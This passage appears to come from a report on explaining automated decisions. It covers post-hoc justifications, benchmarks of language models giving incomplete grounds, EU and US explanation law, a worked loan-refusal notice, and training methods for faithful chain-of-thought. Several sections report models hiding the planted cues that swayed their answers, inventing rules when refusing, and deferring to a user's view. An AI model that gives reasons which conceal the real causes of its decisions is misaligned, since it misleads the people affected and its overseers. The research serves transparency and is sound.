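Babic and colleagues defend justifications that an institution writes after the decision, comparing them to appeals in American federal courts. An appeals judge asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound, not what actually moved the trial judge, who might be biased towards the police. Exceptions include cases with evidence of a bribe. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain how it works.

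The comparison supports judging reasons on their merits, but not presenting them as the cause of the decision. The lender that froze all lending to save cash could truthfully add that the applicant's finances fell short of its standard, but not that it refused the loan for that reason. The comparison also assumes that the reasons constrain someone. A trial judge who gives a reason in public can expect criticism if they ignore it in the next case.

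Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, builds an argument on this kind of constraint. It responds to philosophers, including Zerilli, who hold that human decisions are as opaque as automated ones:

1. People often don't know what caused their decisions, and they sometimes invent reasons without realising it.
2. But when people give a reason, they commit themselves to acting on it, and others criticise them if they don't.
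3. Their later decisions therefore tend to fit the reason, so it becomes a more accurate guide to what they will do.
4. A separate explanation system, such as LIME, can't change the model it explains, so its mistakes persist until a programmer corrects them.
5. So human reasons are sometimes a better guide to future decisions than automated explanations.

The evidence for the third step comes partly from studies of "choice blindness". Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to justify their choice. Many did so without noticing the swap. When they chose between the same two faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In another study, researchers misled participants about their answers to a political question. This changed the participants' opinions, and the change was still there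 a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

These results also show that giving reasons can entrench a mistake. Even when self-regulation works, it comes too late for the first person affected. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant because of their accent but cites a lack of experience. The recruiter may then judge later applicants by their experience, but the first applicant still got a false reason. Peters accepts that commitment can't change the cause of a past decision, and claims only that human reasons are sometimes more reliable.

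Peters's fourth step assumes that one system decides and another explains. But when a language-model agent writes out its reasons before deciding, that text becomes part of the input to its decision, so the reasons can influence what it decides. The next application, however, usually starts a new conversation, in which the agent has no record of its earlier reasons and nobody has criticised it for inconsistency. Arcuschin and colleagues recorded Claude Sonnet 4 giving opposite verdicts on the same debt-to-income ratio, which shows that reasons given in one case need not constrain the next. Peters's contrast therefore seems to hold between cases, though it may fail within a single case.

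An institution could supply the missing commitment itself by recording each reason its agent gives, including the relevant ones in the prompt for later cases, and having a program flag decisions that conflict with them. Someone would have to review these reasons first, or the agent would repeat its early mistakes.

That person also needs to understand the reasons. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) describe Herbert, a manager whose company uses software to rank job applicants. The software ranks one applicant, April, last, perhaps because she is a Black woman. If that is the reason and Herbert follows the ranking without knowing it, he may be responsible for rejecting her but not for discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues argue that a person should often make the final decision and should know the reasons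 for the system's recommendation, so that someone can properly take responsibility.

### Correct decisions with missing grounds

Even when fixed rules determine the right decision, a language model may not give adequate grounds for it. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two responses that correctly reject a claim. One relies on a missed deadline, although a valid waiver had excused the delay. The other recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because the claim isn't covered. Someone who checked only the decisions would give both responses full marks.

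The benchmark covers policies, contracts, administrative rules and basketball transactions. Six open models answered 904 prompts 16 times each, which produced 86,784 responses. A language model extracted the claims from each model's written reasoning, and a program compared them with a reference list of the required grounds. A response had to pass five checks, which the refused public housing application can illustrate:

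| Check | What a complete response would do in the housing case |
|---|---|
| Rule use | Apply the rules on assets and on owning a home |
| Conditions | State that the assets exceed the limit and that the home is suitable to live in |
| Evidence | Point to the facts in the file that support both statements |
| Combination | Explain that either condition is enough for a refusal |
| Outcome | Refuse the application |

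On average, 40.2% of correct answers failed at least one of the other checks. Larger models did better within each family:

| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers with incomplete grounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4% | 36.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% | 25.4% |
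| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7% | 24.8% |

Errors in rule use caused the most failures. Ignoring the combination check lowered the average only to 35.7%, so the models were not just omitting the last step.

The 40.2% is not the share of decisions that lacked a valid argument, because the benchmark can count a valid argument as incomplete. It would do so if a response refused the family because of its assets alone, even though that reason is enough. This strictness suits refusals, because a family that hears only about its assets can't dispute what the agency believes about its home. The test graded the reasoning that models wrote before answering, and a notice written afterwards could be better or worse.

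Telling the models to state every condition, rule and piece of evidence reduced the share of incomplete answers by only 2.0 percentage points in ordinary prose and 1.3 points in a structured form, and neither change was statistically significant. Arunkumar's similar instruction worked much better, perhaps because models there had to name only the facts behind a refusal.

Language models were also poor at noticing what was missing. When Zhao and colleagues gave existing evaluators pairs of correct answers, one complete and one incomplete, the best evaluator scored the complete one higher 57% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 3.1 70B approved 98% of the complete answers but caught only 10% of the incomplete ones. Human experts agreed with the benchmark's labels on 87% of responses, so faulty labels probably don't explain the weak results.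 An institution should therefore draw up its list of required grounds from the rules and not rely on a second model to spot omissions.

### Checking a justification

Before it relies on a justification, an institution should check three things in order:

1. **The facts.** Compare each fact in the justification with the original record, and let the affected person correct it.
2. **The standard.** Find where the institution adopted the standard, and confirm that it was in force on the day of the decision and covers this kind of case. Look for exceptions, such as a waiver, and for other conditions that the justification should mention.
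3. **Matched cases.** Change facts that the justification treats as irrelevant, and see whether the decision stays the same. Then change the facts it relies on, and see whether the decision changes when it should.

The invented lender justifies its refusal by citing income and debt. If that justification is right, everyone who earns $50,000 or less and owes $10,000 should also be refused. The table shows the decisions under the original formula, which includes cards and approves scores of 10 or more, and under the refitted formula, which ignores cards and approves scores of 9 or more.

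| Income | Debt | Cards | Original formula | Refitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $10,000 | 1 | 8, refused | 7, refused |
| $50,000 | $10,000 | 3 | 10, approved | 7, refused |
| $45,000 | $10,000 | 4 | 10, approved | 6, refused |
| $60,000 | $10,000 | 1 | 10, approved | 9, approved |

The original formula fails the test. It even approves someone who earns less than the refused applicant and owes just as much. The refitted formula's decisions for these four people match the justification. The lender can run a similar test on its past decisions by searching for approved applicants who failed the standard it cited in a refusal. This would also help with a bank like Sam's, which could give each applicant a different sensible reason.

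If a language model makes the decisions, some of them will vary by chance, so the lender needs to test many pairs of applications. Suppose the lender makes two versions of each of 200 applications, which differ only in the applicant's neighbourhood. The model makes the same decision on both versions in 182 pairs. In 14 pairs it approves only the version from the richer neighbourhood, and in 4 only the version from the poorer one. The approval rate is therefore (14 − 4) / 200, or 5 percentage points, higher for the richer neighbourhood.

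If the neighbourhood made no difference, each of the 18 split decisions would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is based on this idea. But a lender that tested 20 irrelevant factors would have nearly an even chance of finding at least one such split. Arcuschin and colleagues allowed for this by dividing their 5% threshold by the number of factors they tested. With 20 factors the threshold would be 0.25%, so the lender would need more pairs before it could conclude that the neighbourhood mattered.

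An unstated influence on a decision may or may not be wrong. In the hiring test, QwQ-32B chose to interview candidates 4 percentage points more often when their CVs showed better Spanish, and rarely gave this as a reason. If the job involved Spanish-speaking customers, Spanish would be a good reason and the employer should state it. For other jobs, the employer would have to explain why Spanish counted.

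Consistency also doesn't show that a standard is legitimate. The rule about red sports cars would pass the matched-case test if the hospital stated it openly and applied it to every patient. Comparing results at one moment can also miss a change of standard. Babic and colleagues imagine doctors who treat the sickest patients during a flu outbreak, find that most of those patients are White, and switch to treating the poorest. The treated patients may then look balanced as a group, even though people who fell ill in different weeks faced different rules. The institution should therefore compare cases from before and after any change, and justify the change.

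If a justification fails these checks, the institution should not simply have the agent rewrite it until it fits the refusal. The hypothetical lender would first have to decide whether it can defend approving people with three cards while refusing others with the same income and debt. If it can't, it should stop counting cards and reconsider every application where the number of cards determined the outcome.

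## Combining the three in one notice

Suppose the invented lender decides it can defend counting credit cards, and stands by its refusal of the applicant who earns $50,000, owes $10,000 and has one card. It now has to tell the applicant, in one notice, how it decided, why, and what they can do next. The law sets some of the content, and most of its requirements concern accuracy.

### What the law requires

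Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and to "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers decisions based on high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

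In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian government, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain that the list includes systems for hiring, university admissions, public benefits and credit scoring. They argue that the right applies whenever a system could substantially influence the result, even if a person makes the final decision.

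It is less clear when people can start using this right. In 2026 the EU passed the Digital Omnibus, which postponed many duties for high-risk systems. Under the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but three sections of Chapter III are postponed until 2 December 2027 for the systems on the list. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not cover it. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the amendments did not change the dates of other duties. However, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that until those rules apply, no system is high-risk and nobody has a right to an explanation under Article 86, and the wording doesn't settle whether that is correct.

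Many European borrowers already have a similar right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When an institution makes a significant decision about someone by automated means alone, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An algorithm had rated a woman as too financially unreliable for a phone contract, and the company refused to explain, partly to protect its trade secrets. The European consumer organisation BEUC's position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) reports that the Court required an intelligible account of "the procedure and principles" behind her result. The account must be detailed enough for the person to use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

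The Court also held that handing over a complex formula would not be enough, and that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A counterfactual explanation can therefore meet the duty, but the Court did not require it to describe a change the person could make.

If the GDPR already gives someone an explanation, Article 86 adds nothing. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) suggests that the article will matter most when a system merely advises an official, or when it uses no personal data.

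In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The regulation's official interpretation adds that the reasons must be factors the lender scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

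| Law | What the institution has to tell the person | Main goal |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Accuracy, as a basis for contestation |
| GDPR | How the system used the person's data to reach the result | Accuracy, as a basis for contestation |
| Regulation B | The specific principal reasons for refusing credit | Accuracy |

None of these three laws requires an institution to defend the standard it applied or to tell people how to qualify next time, so a lender could comply with all of them and still leave an applicant with no idea what to do.

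### What AI developers tell their models to say

AI developers have published rules for a different kind of refusal, in which a model turns down a user's request. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere. It doesn't have to give its reasons, but it must not deliberately give a weaker answer while pretending to do its best.

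The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published in May 2024 and revised several times since, described the ideal refusal as one that cites the exact rule the model is following without assuming anything about the user's motives. OpenAI admitted that it wasn't training its models to do this, because citing a rule could sound preachy and models sometimes cited rules that did not exist, such as a ban on pictures of fruit with human features. Instead, it was training them to say that they "can't" help, with few details, and wrote that it was not happy with this.

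Both documents favour accuracy, but mainly about the fact that the model is refusing. Anthropic's rule also offers a little recourse, since the user learns to try somewhere else. Neither requires a justification. That may be enough when a chatbot won't write a story, but someone refused a loan needs the reasons. Part of this approach does carry over to such cases. An agent that doesn't know why a person was refused should say so and not make up a reason.

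### A notice for the invented loan

The lender could write this notice, which includes a route for contestation:

| Goal | What the lender writes |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | "We have refused your loan application. A scoring formula made this decision, and no employee reviewed it." |
| Accuracy | "The formula used your income of $50,000, from your application, and your debt of $10,000 and one credit card, from your credit report of 1 December." |
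| Accuracy | "Your income added 10 points, your debt took off 3 and your card added 1. That makes 8, and we approve from 10. The main reasons for the refusal were that you have fewer credit cards and a lower income than people who narrowly qualify." |
| Contestation | "If any of these facts is wrong, or you have other evidence that you can afford the loan, please tell us before you follow the advice below. A loan officer who can change the decision will reply within 14 days." |
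| Justification | "We lend only to people who are at least 80% likely to repay, because a default damages the borrower's credit record and raises what we charge everyone else. In our records, 70% of people with your income, debt and number of cards repaid a loan like this. We count cards because people with several have usually passed other banks' checks." |
| Recourse | "If you repay $7,000 of your debt without borrowing the money, or your income rises to $60,000, and nothing else in your file changes, we will approve this loan if you reapply by 31 March." |
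| Recourse | "More credit cards would also raise your score today. We advise against opening any for this reason, because they would not make the loan easier to repay and we may stop counting them." |

Contestation comes before the advice because an applicant whose file contains a stranger's debt should not start paying it off. By setting a deadline, the lender makes a promise and takes on the risk that its formula will change before the applicant has had time to act. The risk is small here, because both changes would also succeed under the refitted formula, which ignores cards and approves scores of 9 or more. Repaying $7,000 would bring the applicant's score under that formula to 9.1, and the raise would bring it to exactly 9.

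The notice names cards and income as the main reasons but advises the applicant to repay debt. This looks like a mistake, but it isn't. One method that the interpretation of Regulation B allows is to compare the applicant's points for each fact with the average for people whose total was at or just above the cut-off. Suppose the lender's records show these averages:

| Fact | Applicant's points | Average for people who narrowly qualify | Shortfall |
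|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Debt | −3 | −3.5 | None |
| Credit cards | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The applicant owes less than most people who narrowly qualify, so debt was not a main reason for the refusal. Repaying it may still be the easiest way to gain 2 points. If the lender sent only the advice to repay debt, the applicant would probably conclude that they had borrowed too much.

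The interpretation also allows a comparison with all applicants, which could produce different main reasons. The lender should therefore choose its method before seeing any results, as Sullivan and Kasirzadeh recommend to prevent explanation hacking.

The interpretation suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. That makes sense when the decision is based on a score, but when each reason is enough to disqualify the applicant, as in the public housing case, the notice should list them all.

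### Whether to disclose the credit cards

The lender might prefer not to mention cards, since some readers will ignore its advice and open two more. Without them, the notice would still be correct about income and debt, and would encourage less gaming. But a US lender could not leave cards out, because they were the applicant's largest shortfall. The interpretation of Regulation B gives a car's age as an example of a reason that lenders must disclose even if applicants can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

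The lender has more choice about whether to disclose the points. It could list the number of cards as a reason without revealing that each card is worth one point. But the formula uses only three facts and whole-number weights, so applicants could probably guess it by comparing notices.

In Europe, the lender might claim that the weights are a trade secret. The Court held in C-203/22 that a company can't simply refuse on these grounds. It has to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

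If the lender expects mentioning cards to cause too much gaming, it should stop counting them. Otherwise, it would have to hide one of its main reasons from the people it refuses.

### Explanations that people can safely act on

An agent can turn the lender's figures into a notice, but it may change their meaning. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, argues that a language model's explanations of its own decisions should be faithful and *actionable*, where actionable means that they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. Actionability is broader than recourse, because a notice that leads someone to correct their file is actionable even if it includes no advice on how to qualify.

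The paper argues that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation but may find a faithful one too technical to use, so explanations must be both faithful and actionable. It recommends using language models to translate the output of more reliable explanation methods into plain language, with three safeguards: a restrictive prompt, a fixed output structure, and a step that verifies the text.

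For the hypothetical lender, a program would supply the facts, the points and the changes it had tested, and the agent would write one passage for each row of the notice. Another program would then check that every number matched and that the agent had added no new reasons. The agent could not replace cards with debt just because debt sounded like a better reason.

The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how well these safeguards work. Its main claim also has exceptions. In Arunkumar's tests, for example, some explanations omitted a reason but still gave advice that worked, though a reader couldn't have known that the advice was safe to follow.

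### When nothing the person can change would help

Suppose the applicant also has the bankruptcy from the earlier example, which takes off 6 points and leaves a score of 2. Repaying the whole debt would raise the score to 5. The applicant would then need an income of $75,000 to reach 10 without getting more cards.

The lender could technically offer this as recourse, but few people can raise their income by half. It would be more honest to write: "To qualify now, you would need to repay all your debt and earn $75,000. If that is not realistic, we do not expect you to qualify while the bankruptcy is on your file. It will come off in June 2030." The lender should add that the applicant would still be 2 points short then, because removing the bankruptcy would only bring the score back to 8. Otherwise the applicant might wait for years and be refused again.

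With no useful advice to give, the notice should spend more space on justification. The applicant can reasonably ask why a bankruptcy counts for 6 points, and whether people with an old one really default more often than people with a recent one. They also need to know how to submit evidence that the formula ignores.

The lender might be able to offer a smaller loan, but it should describe this as a different loan. If it knows that other lenders use different criteria, it can say so, as long as it doesn't suggest that they will approve the applicant.

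### When the real reason is indefensible

Sam's bank refused him because it required a credit score of 720 from Black applicants and about 660 from white ones. Suppose an agent discovers this while preparing his notice. Writing that his score of 680 was too low would hide the real reason. A notice saying that the bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard would be accurate, but the bank would still be discriminating against him.

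No wording can solve this problem, so the agent should not send a refusal. It should pass the case to someone who can suspend the rule and tell Sam only what is true at that point: "We have found a problem in how we assessed your application. We are reviewing it and have not made a final decision."

The bank then has to choose one threshold for everyone. If it chooses 660, it should approve Sam. If it chooses 720, it can refuse him and truthfully cite his score, but it must also refuse white applicants with scores between 660 and 720. If it applied 720 only to Sam, the new explanation would be another rationalisation. The bank also has to reopen the cases of everyone it refused under the old rule, since most of them can't find out what happened.

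The 65-year-old's case is harder because the bank may believe it can lawfully use age. If its lawyers agree, the notice should give age as the main reason and justify using it. If the bank is too embarrassed to put this in writing, it has good reason to change the rule.

### When fraud or security rules justify saying less

A lender may have good reasons not to tell a suspected fraudster which detail raised suspicion. The law makes some allowance for this. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that the AI Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and Article 86 is also subject to exceptions in other EU and national laws. Anti-money-laundering laws can even forbid a bank from telling customers that it has reported them.

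There is a large difference between withholding a reason and replacing it. If a fraud check stopped the loan, the lender could write one of these:

| What the lender writes | Is it acceptable? |
|---|---|
| "Your application did not pass our fraud checks because your phone number appears in four other applications." | Yes, unless it would help people avoid the check |
| "Your application did not pass our fraud checks. We cannot give details, but you can prove your identity at any branch." | Yes, in most cases |
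| "We cannot give you the reasons for this decision. You can ask for an independent review." | Only if the law or a serious risk prevents the lender from mentioning fraud |
| "Your income was too low." | No, because it is false |

The last sentence is the easiest to send because it raises no questions, but an honest applicant who believes it might spend months trying to earn more. The second sentence tells a fraudster little, since they probably already suspect that the lender checks for fraud, and it gives an honest person a way to clear their name.

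The less the notice reveals, the more the applicant depends on the reviewer, who needs to see the reasons the lender has withheld. BEUC proposes that an institution that thinks it owes no explanation should have to say why within a short, fixed time. This would discourage lenders from labelling ordinary refusals as fraud cases to avoid explaining them.

The same distinction applies to computer security. An agent that denies someone access to a document may need to hide which rule blocked them, but it can still tell them that they lack permission and whom to ask.

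### What a person needs to contest a decision

A way to contest a decision is of little use to people without evidence. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should lead an institution, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. They distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. A bank that wants to lend to people who will repay makes a *normatively* incorrect decision when it refuses someone who would have repaid. Its decision is *epistemically* incorrect when it refuses someone even though people with the same facts are actually likely enough to repay to meet the bank's threshold.

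The hypothetical lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 70% of people like the applicant repay. If the 70% figure is right, the refusal is epistemically correct, even though the applicant would probably have repaid the loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues then prove that three common types of explanation can't show that a decision was epistemically incorrect, even if people's intuitions about them are right:

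- A *counterfactual explanation* may show that the model would approve someone almost identical. If such similar people should get the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong. But it may be the other person's approval.
- *LIME* may show that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances, which seems absurd. This means that some of the model's estimates for similar applications are off, but the errors may be too small to change any decision.
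- *Anchors*, a method that finds facts that are nearly always enough for a given decision, may show that the model refuses people whom a sensible rule would approve. Again, the mistake may concern a similar person and not the applicant.

The intuitions can also be wrong. A bank has good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

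These proofs are about overturning a decision, but a suspicious counterfactual can often still justify a review, which is all Huang and Grote ask of it. Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside ethical objections. For example, if Kenji would have got the job had he been white, he has a strong complaint even if the employer's prediction about him was accurate.

They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal:

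| Evidence | What the institution has to provide | How it could help the invented applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect facts | The person's file, and a way to rerun the decision with corrections | The debt belongs to a stranger, and without it the score is 11 |
| *Predictive multiplicity*, or disagreement among equally good models | The share of those models that would approve | 12 of 20 models would approve |
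| *Overruling evidence*, which the system did not consider | A way to submit it, and someone to assess it | A relative has agreed to repay the loan if the applicant can't |

Predictive multiplicity is the least familiar ground for complaint, although it is also one reason advice can fail after retraining. Suppose the lender trains 20 equally accurate models, and 12 approve the applicant while 8 refuse. Either the 12 approvals or the 8 refusals are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

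This lower bound is the smaller of the two shares, so it can never exceed 50% and can't by itself show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. The case for reversal is stronger when most of the models would approve, because the applicant then lost the loan through an arbitrary choice of model. If only 1 of the 20 would approve, the disagreement hardly supports even a review. The calculation also depends on the facts being correct. All 20 models could refuse an applicant because a stranger's debt was recorded in their file by mistake, so the lender should let people check their files first.

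Overruling evidence is the most flexible kind. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts. They also prove that extra facts do not, on average, lead to more mistakes by someone who makes the best possible use of them. Real loan officers fall short of this ideal, and applicants will mostly submit evidence in their own favour. The proof is therefore a good reason to read what people send, but not to accept all of it. The lender's formula also has no points for a relative's guarantee, so the applicant has to persuade a person that the guarantee makes enough difference.

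Providing all this would be expensive, because the lender would have to train extra models and answer every submission. It might also have to reveal commercial secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest a decision means little without the evidence, and that an institution unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. They suggest that the GDPR already entitles people to all three kinds. The argument is strongest for overruling evidence, because the GDPR explicitly lets people express their point of view when it allows a fully automated decision. It is much less certain that the GDPR also entitles them to know how many other models would have approved them.

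### Letting people test their own changes

The lender can't anticipate every suspicion an applicant might have, however carefully it writes its notice. Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own counterfactual questions to the model.

The main example is Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder. Employers rejected him for low-skilled service jobs after he scored badly on a personality test. Under this proposal, he could have asked whether a better test score would have got him an interview, and then whether being of a different race would have. If the score had made the difference, he could have used his past job reports to argue that his condition didn't affect his work. No employer could have known in advance that he needed this counterfactual, since another applicant with the same score might have had no such reports.

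The proposal also makes explanation hacking harder, because the institution no longer chooses which counterfactuals people see. But the number of questions has to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about the people in its training data. Huang and Grote would set the limit according to what is at stake, which suggests allowing more questions about a mortgage than about a store card.

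People then have to decide how to use their questions. They could test their most plausible suspicion first, or spread their questions across different kinds of facts, such as demographic and financial ones. Either way, they may miss what matters. Behm knew his diagnosis but might not have realised that it had anything to do with a personality test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest publishing which facts the model relies on most, and providing caseworkers who know the system and can suggest what to ask.

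They admit that caseworkers cost money and that questions can help people game the system, which may mostly benefit those who are already well off. The invented lender's applicants could ask a question to find out that two more cards would be enough. The lender could limit questions to facts that an applicant disputes or believes are discriminatory, and could itself test the advice. But applicants would then depend on the lender to find their best route to approval.

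None of this is necessary for a formula with three facts, because the points in the notice already let the applicant work out the result of any change to their income, debt or cards. The questions become useful when a model combines hundreds of facts, or when a language model makes the decision and nobody can write down the points. With a language model, the lender should run each altered application many times, as it would to test its own explanations, and tell the applicant how often the model approved it.

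## Training an agent towards each goal

A lender that has decided what its notices should contain can instruct a language model to write them or train one to do so. Training requires a way to tell good notices from bad ones. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers give the model examples to imitate. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes several attempts at each task, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model may get worse at anything the score doesn't measure.

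There is much more evidence about training for accuracy than for the other two goals:

| Goal | What earns a high score | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A reader of the explanation can predict what the model would do on an altered input | Tested on language models, mostly with planted cues |
| Recourse | The decision function approves the person after they follow the advice | Tested on systems that output new values for facts, but apparently not on models that write notices |
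| Justification | The reasons match a written policy or an expert's argument | A design only; the nearest tested method rewards correct decisions and a polite tone |

When fixed rules determine the decision, training may be unnecessary because a program can compute the reasons and put them in the prompt. Training is more useful when a language model makes the decision.

### Rewarding explanations that predict decisions

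Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned counterfactual simulatability into a reward. They trained the reasoning that a model writes before it answers a question with two options:

1. Write pairs of inputs. In one version of the method, the original question contains a planted cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and the altered question omits it. In the other version, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least".
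2. Run the model on both inputs, and save its answers and its reasoning about the original.
3. Show a second model, the *simulator*, the original question, reasoning and answer, and ask it to predict the answer to the altered question. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning, for instance to state that the professor's opinion changed its answer. Allow up to ten attempts.
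5. Train the model to produce the faithful reasoning more often and the unfaithful reasoning less often. Then repeat the process with new samples.

Suppose an applicant's file contains a branch manager's note saying that the applicant looks like a bad risk. The invented lender's model refuses the application, but would approve it without the note. If the reasoning includes only debt, the simulator will probably predict a refusal with or without the note, and the reasoning will get no reward. It would get the reward if it included the fact that the note decided the outcome.

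Hase and Potts measured how often the simulator detected that a planted cue had changed the answer, and how often it correctly found that a cue hadn't. The score is the square root of the product of the two rates, so reasoning that led the simulator to flag every cue would score zero. Training raised this score by 35 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator went from detecting 12% of the influential cues to 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases.

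On general questions, training raised the simulator's accuracy by only 2 points, and some of that gain didn't come from better explanations. On two of the four datasets, the simulator also got better at predicting from the model's answers alone, so the answers themselves had become more predictable. A lender's model could score well in the same way while serving applicants badly. For example, if it refused everyone with any debt, its decisions would be very easy to explain.

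Training worked much better than instructions. Even with a prompt that described the simulator test, Qwen3-235B scored about 25 points below the trained version. Rewriting also worked better than reinforcement learning alone, which needed more than ten hours to match the score rewriting reached in two. On cues that had not appeared in training, rewriting reached 81, while reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting barely changed its length.

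The method had less effect on cues that argued against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 53 to 57 on these cues and from 34 to 72 on cues that argued for an answer. Many of the facts in a loan file are reasons not to approve, so a lender should test them separately. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between planted cues and general questions. A model that learned to report a manager's note might therefore still explain poorly how it weighed income against debt.

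The reward also doesn't improve decisions. In one example, a user described eating the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and added that she didn't think it was a big deal. After training, the model's reasoning described the act as inconsiderate, then continued, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". This was more accurate than the original reasoning, but the answer still deferred to the user. A loan model trained this way might keep using applicants' religion in its decisions while disclosing this in its explanations.

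### Teaching a model to predict its own decisions

A prediction of whether one particular change would alter a decision is easier to score than a full explanation, because there is a single correct reply. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as "Hint: A". The model had to say whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. The researchers obtained the correct replies by rerunning the model without the hint. The trained model was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

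One difficulty is that training can change the model's decisions, so the examples may end up describing how it used to behave. *Introspective Coupling* tests a remedy, which is to add a penalty whenever the model departs from its original behaviour:

training loss = error in explanations + λ × change in behaviour,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The model still changed somewhat, but its explanations mostly kept up. When its new behaviour conflicted with the old examples, its explanations matched the new behaviour 79% and 82% of the time in two tests of deference to users. In a third test, the model had to say whether its refusal of a request depended on the user's stated role, such as fiction writer or kindergarten teacher. There the figure was 63%. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

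The examples cannot be too out of date. When the researchers added wrong examples, the explanations tracked the model's behaviour as long as at least 70% of the examples agreed with it, and failed when 60% or fewer did. A lender could probably reuse its examples after a small update to its model, but would need to check them after a large one.

Each of these experiments used a single kind of cue. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE, their system of prompt-editing experiments, to get more varied training data. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each claim was that a particular prompt edit would change the model's behaviour, and the model had to answer yes or no.

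Both models improved on new conversations, including some from a source not used in training, and on planted cues, which they had not been trained on. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that it would have judged a story differently if the user had not given their opinion. After training, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model made the opposite error, giving that answer in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, even after training.

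On the new conversations, both models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without special training. A capable separate model can therefore do much of this work, and a lender has to choose whether to train the model that decides or another one that explains. Li and colleagues' results favour training the model that decides, since Llama 3.1 8B was exactly right about Qwen3-8B only 58.1% of the time after the same training. Karvonen and colleagues tested the same two models on varied conversations and found no advantage in having a model explain itself. They suggest that a model may need to learn its general habits from many examples before any inside knowledge helps. A separate explainer has the practical benefit that training it cannot alter anyone's decision.

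If the lender does train the deciding model, it can limit changes to the model's decisions with a penalty like the one in *Introspective Coupling*. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B and found that the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts hardly changed. The penalty did not improve the model's predictions.

### Why full explanations are harder to train

An applicant needs an explanation rather than a yes or no answer to someone else's question, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write full reports on their behaviour. Each training example listed the causes, the experiments that supported them, and the hypotheses that other experiments ruled out.

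The larger model became better at citing a planted cue as the reason for its answer only when the cue had made the difference, and its accuracy rose from 59% to 68%. The smaller model didn't improve. On questions where a user had stated an opinion, the smaller model cited that opinion in 84% of the cases where it had affected the answer, but also in 82% of those where it hadn't.

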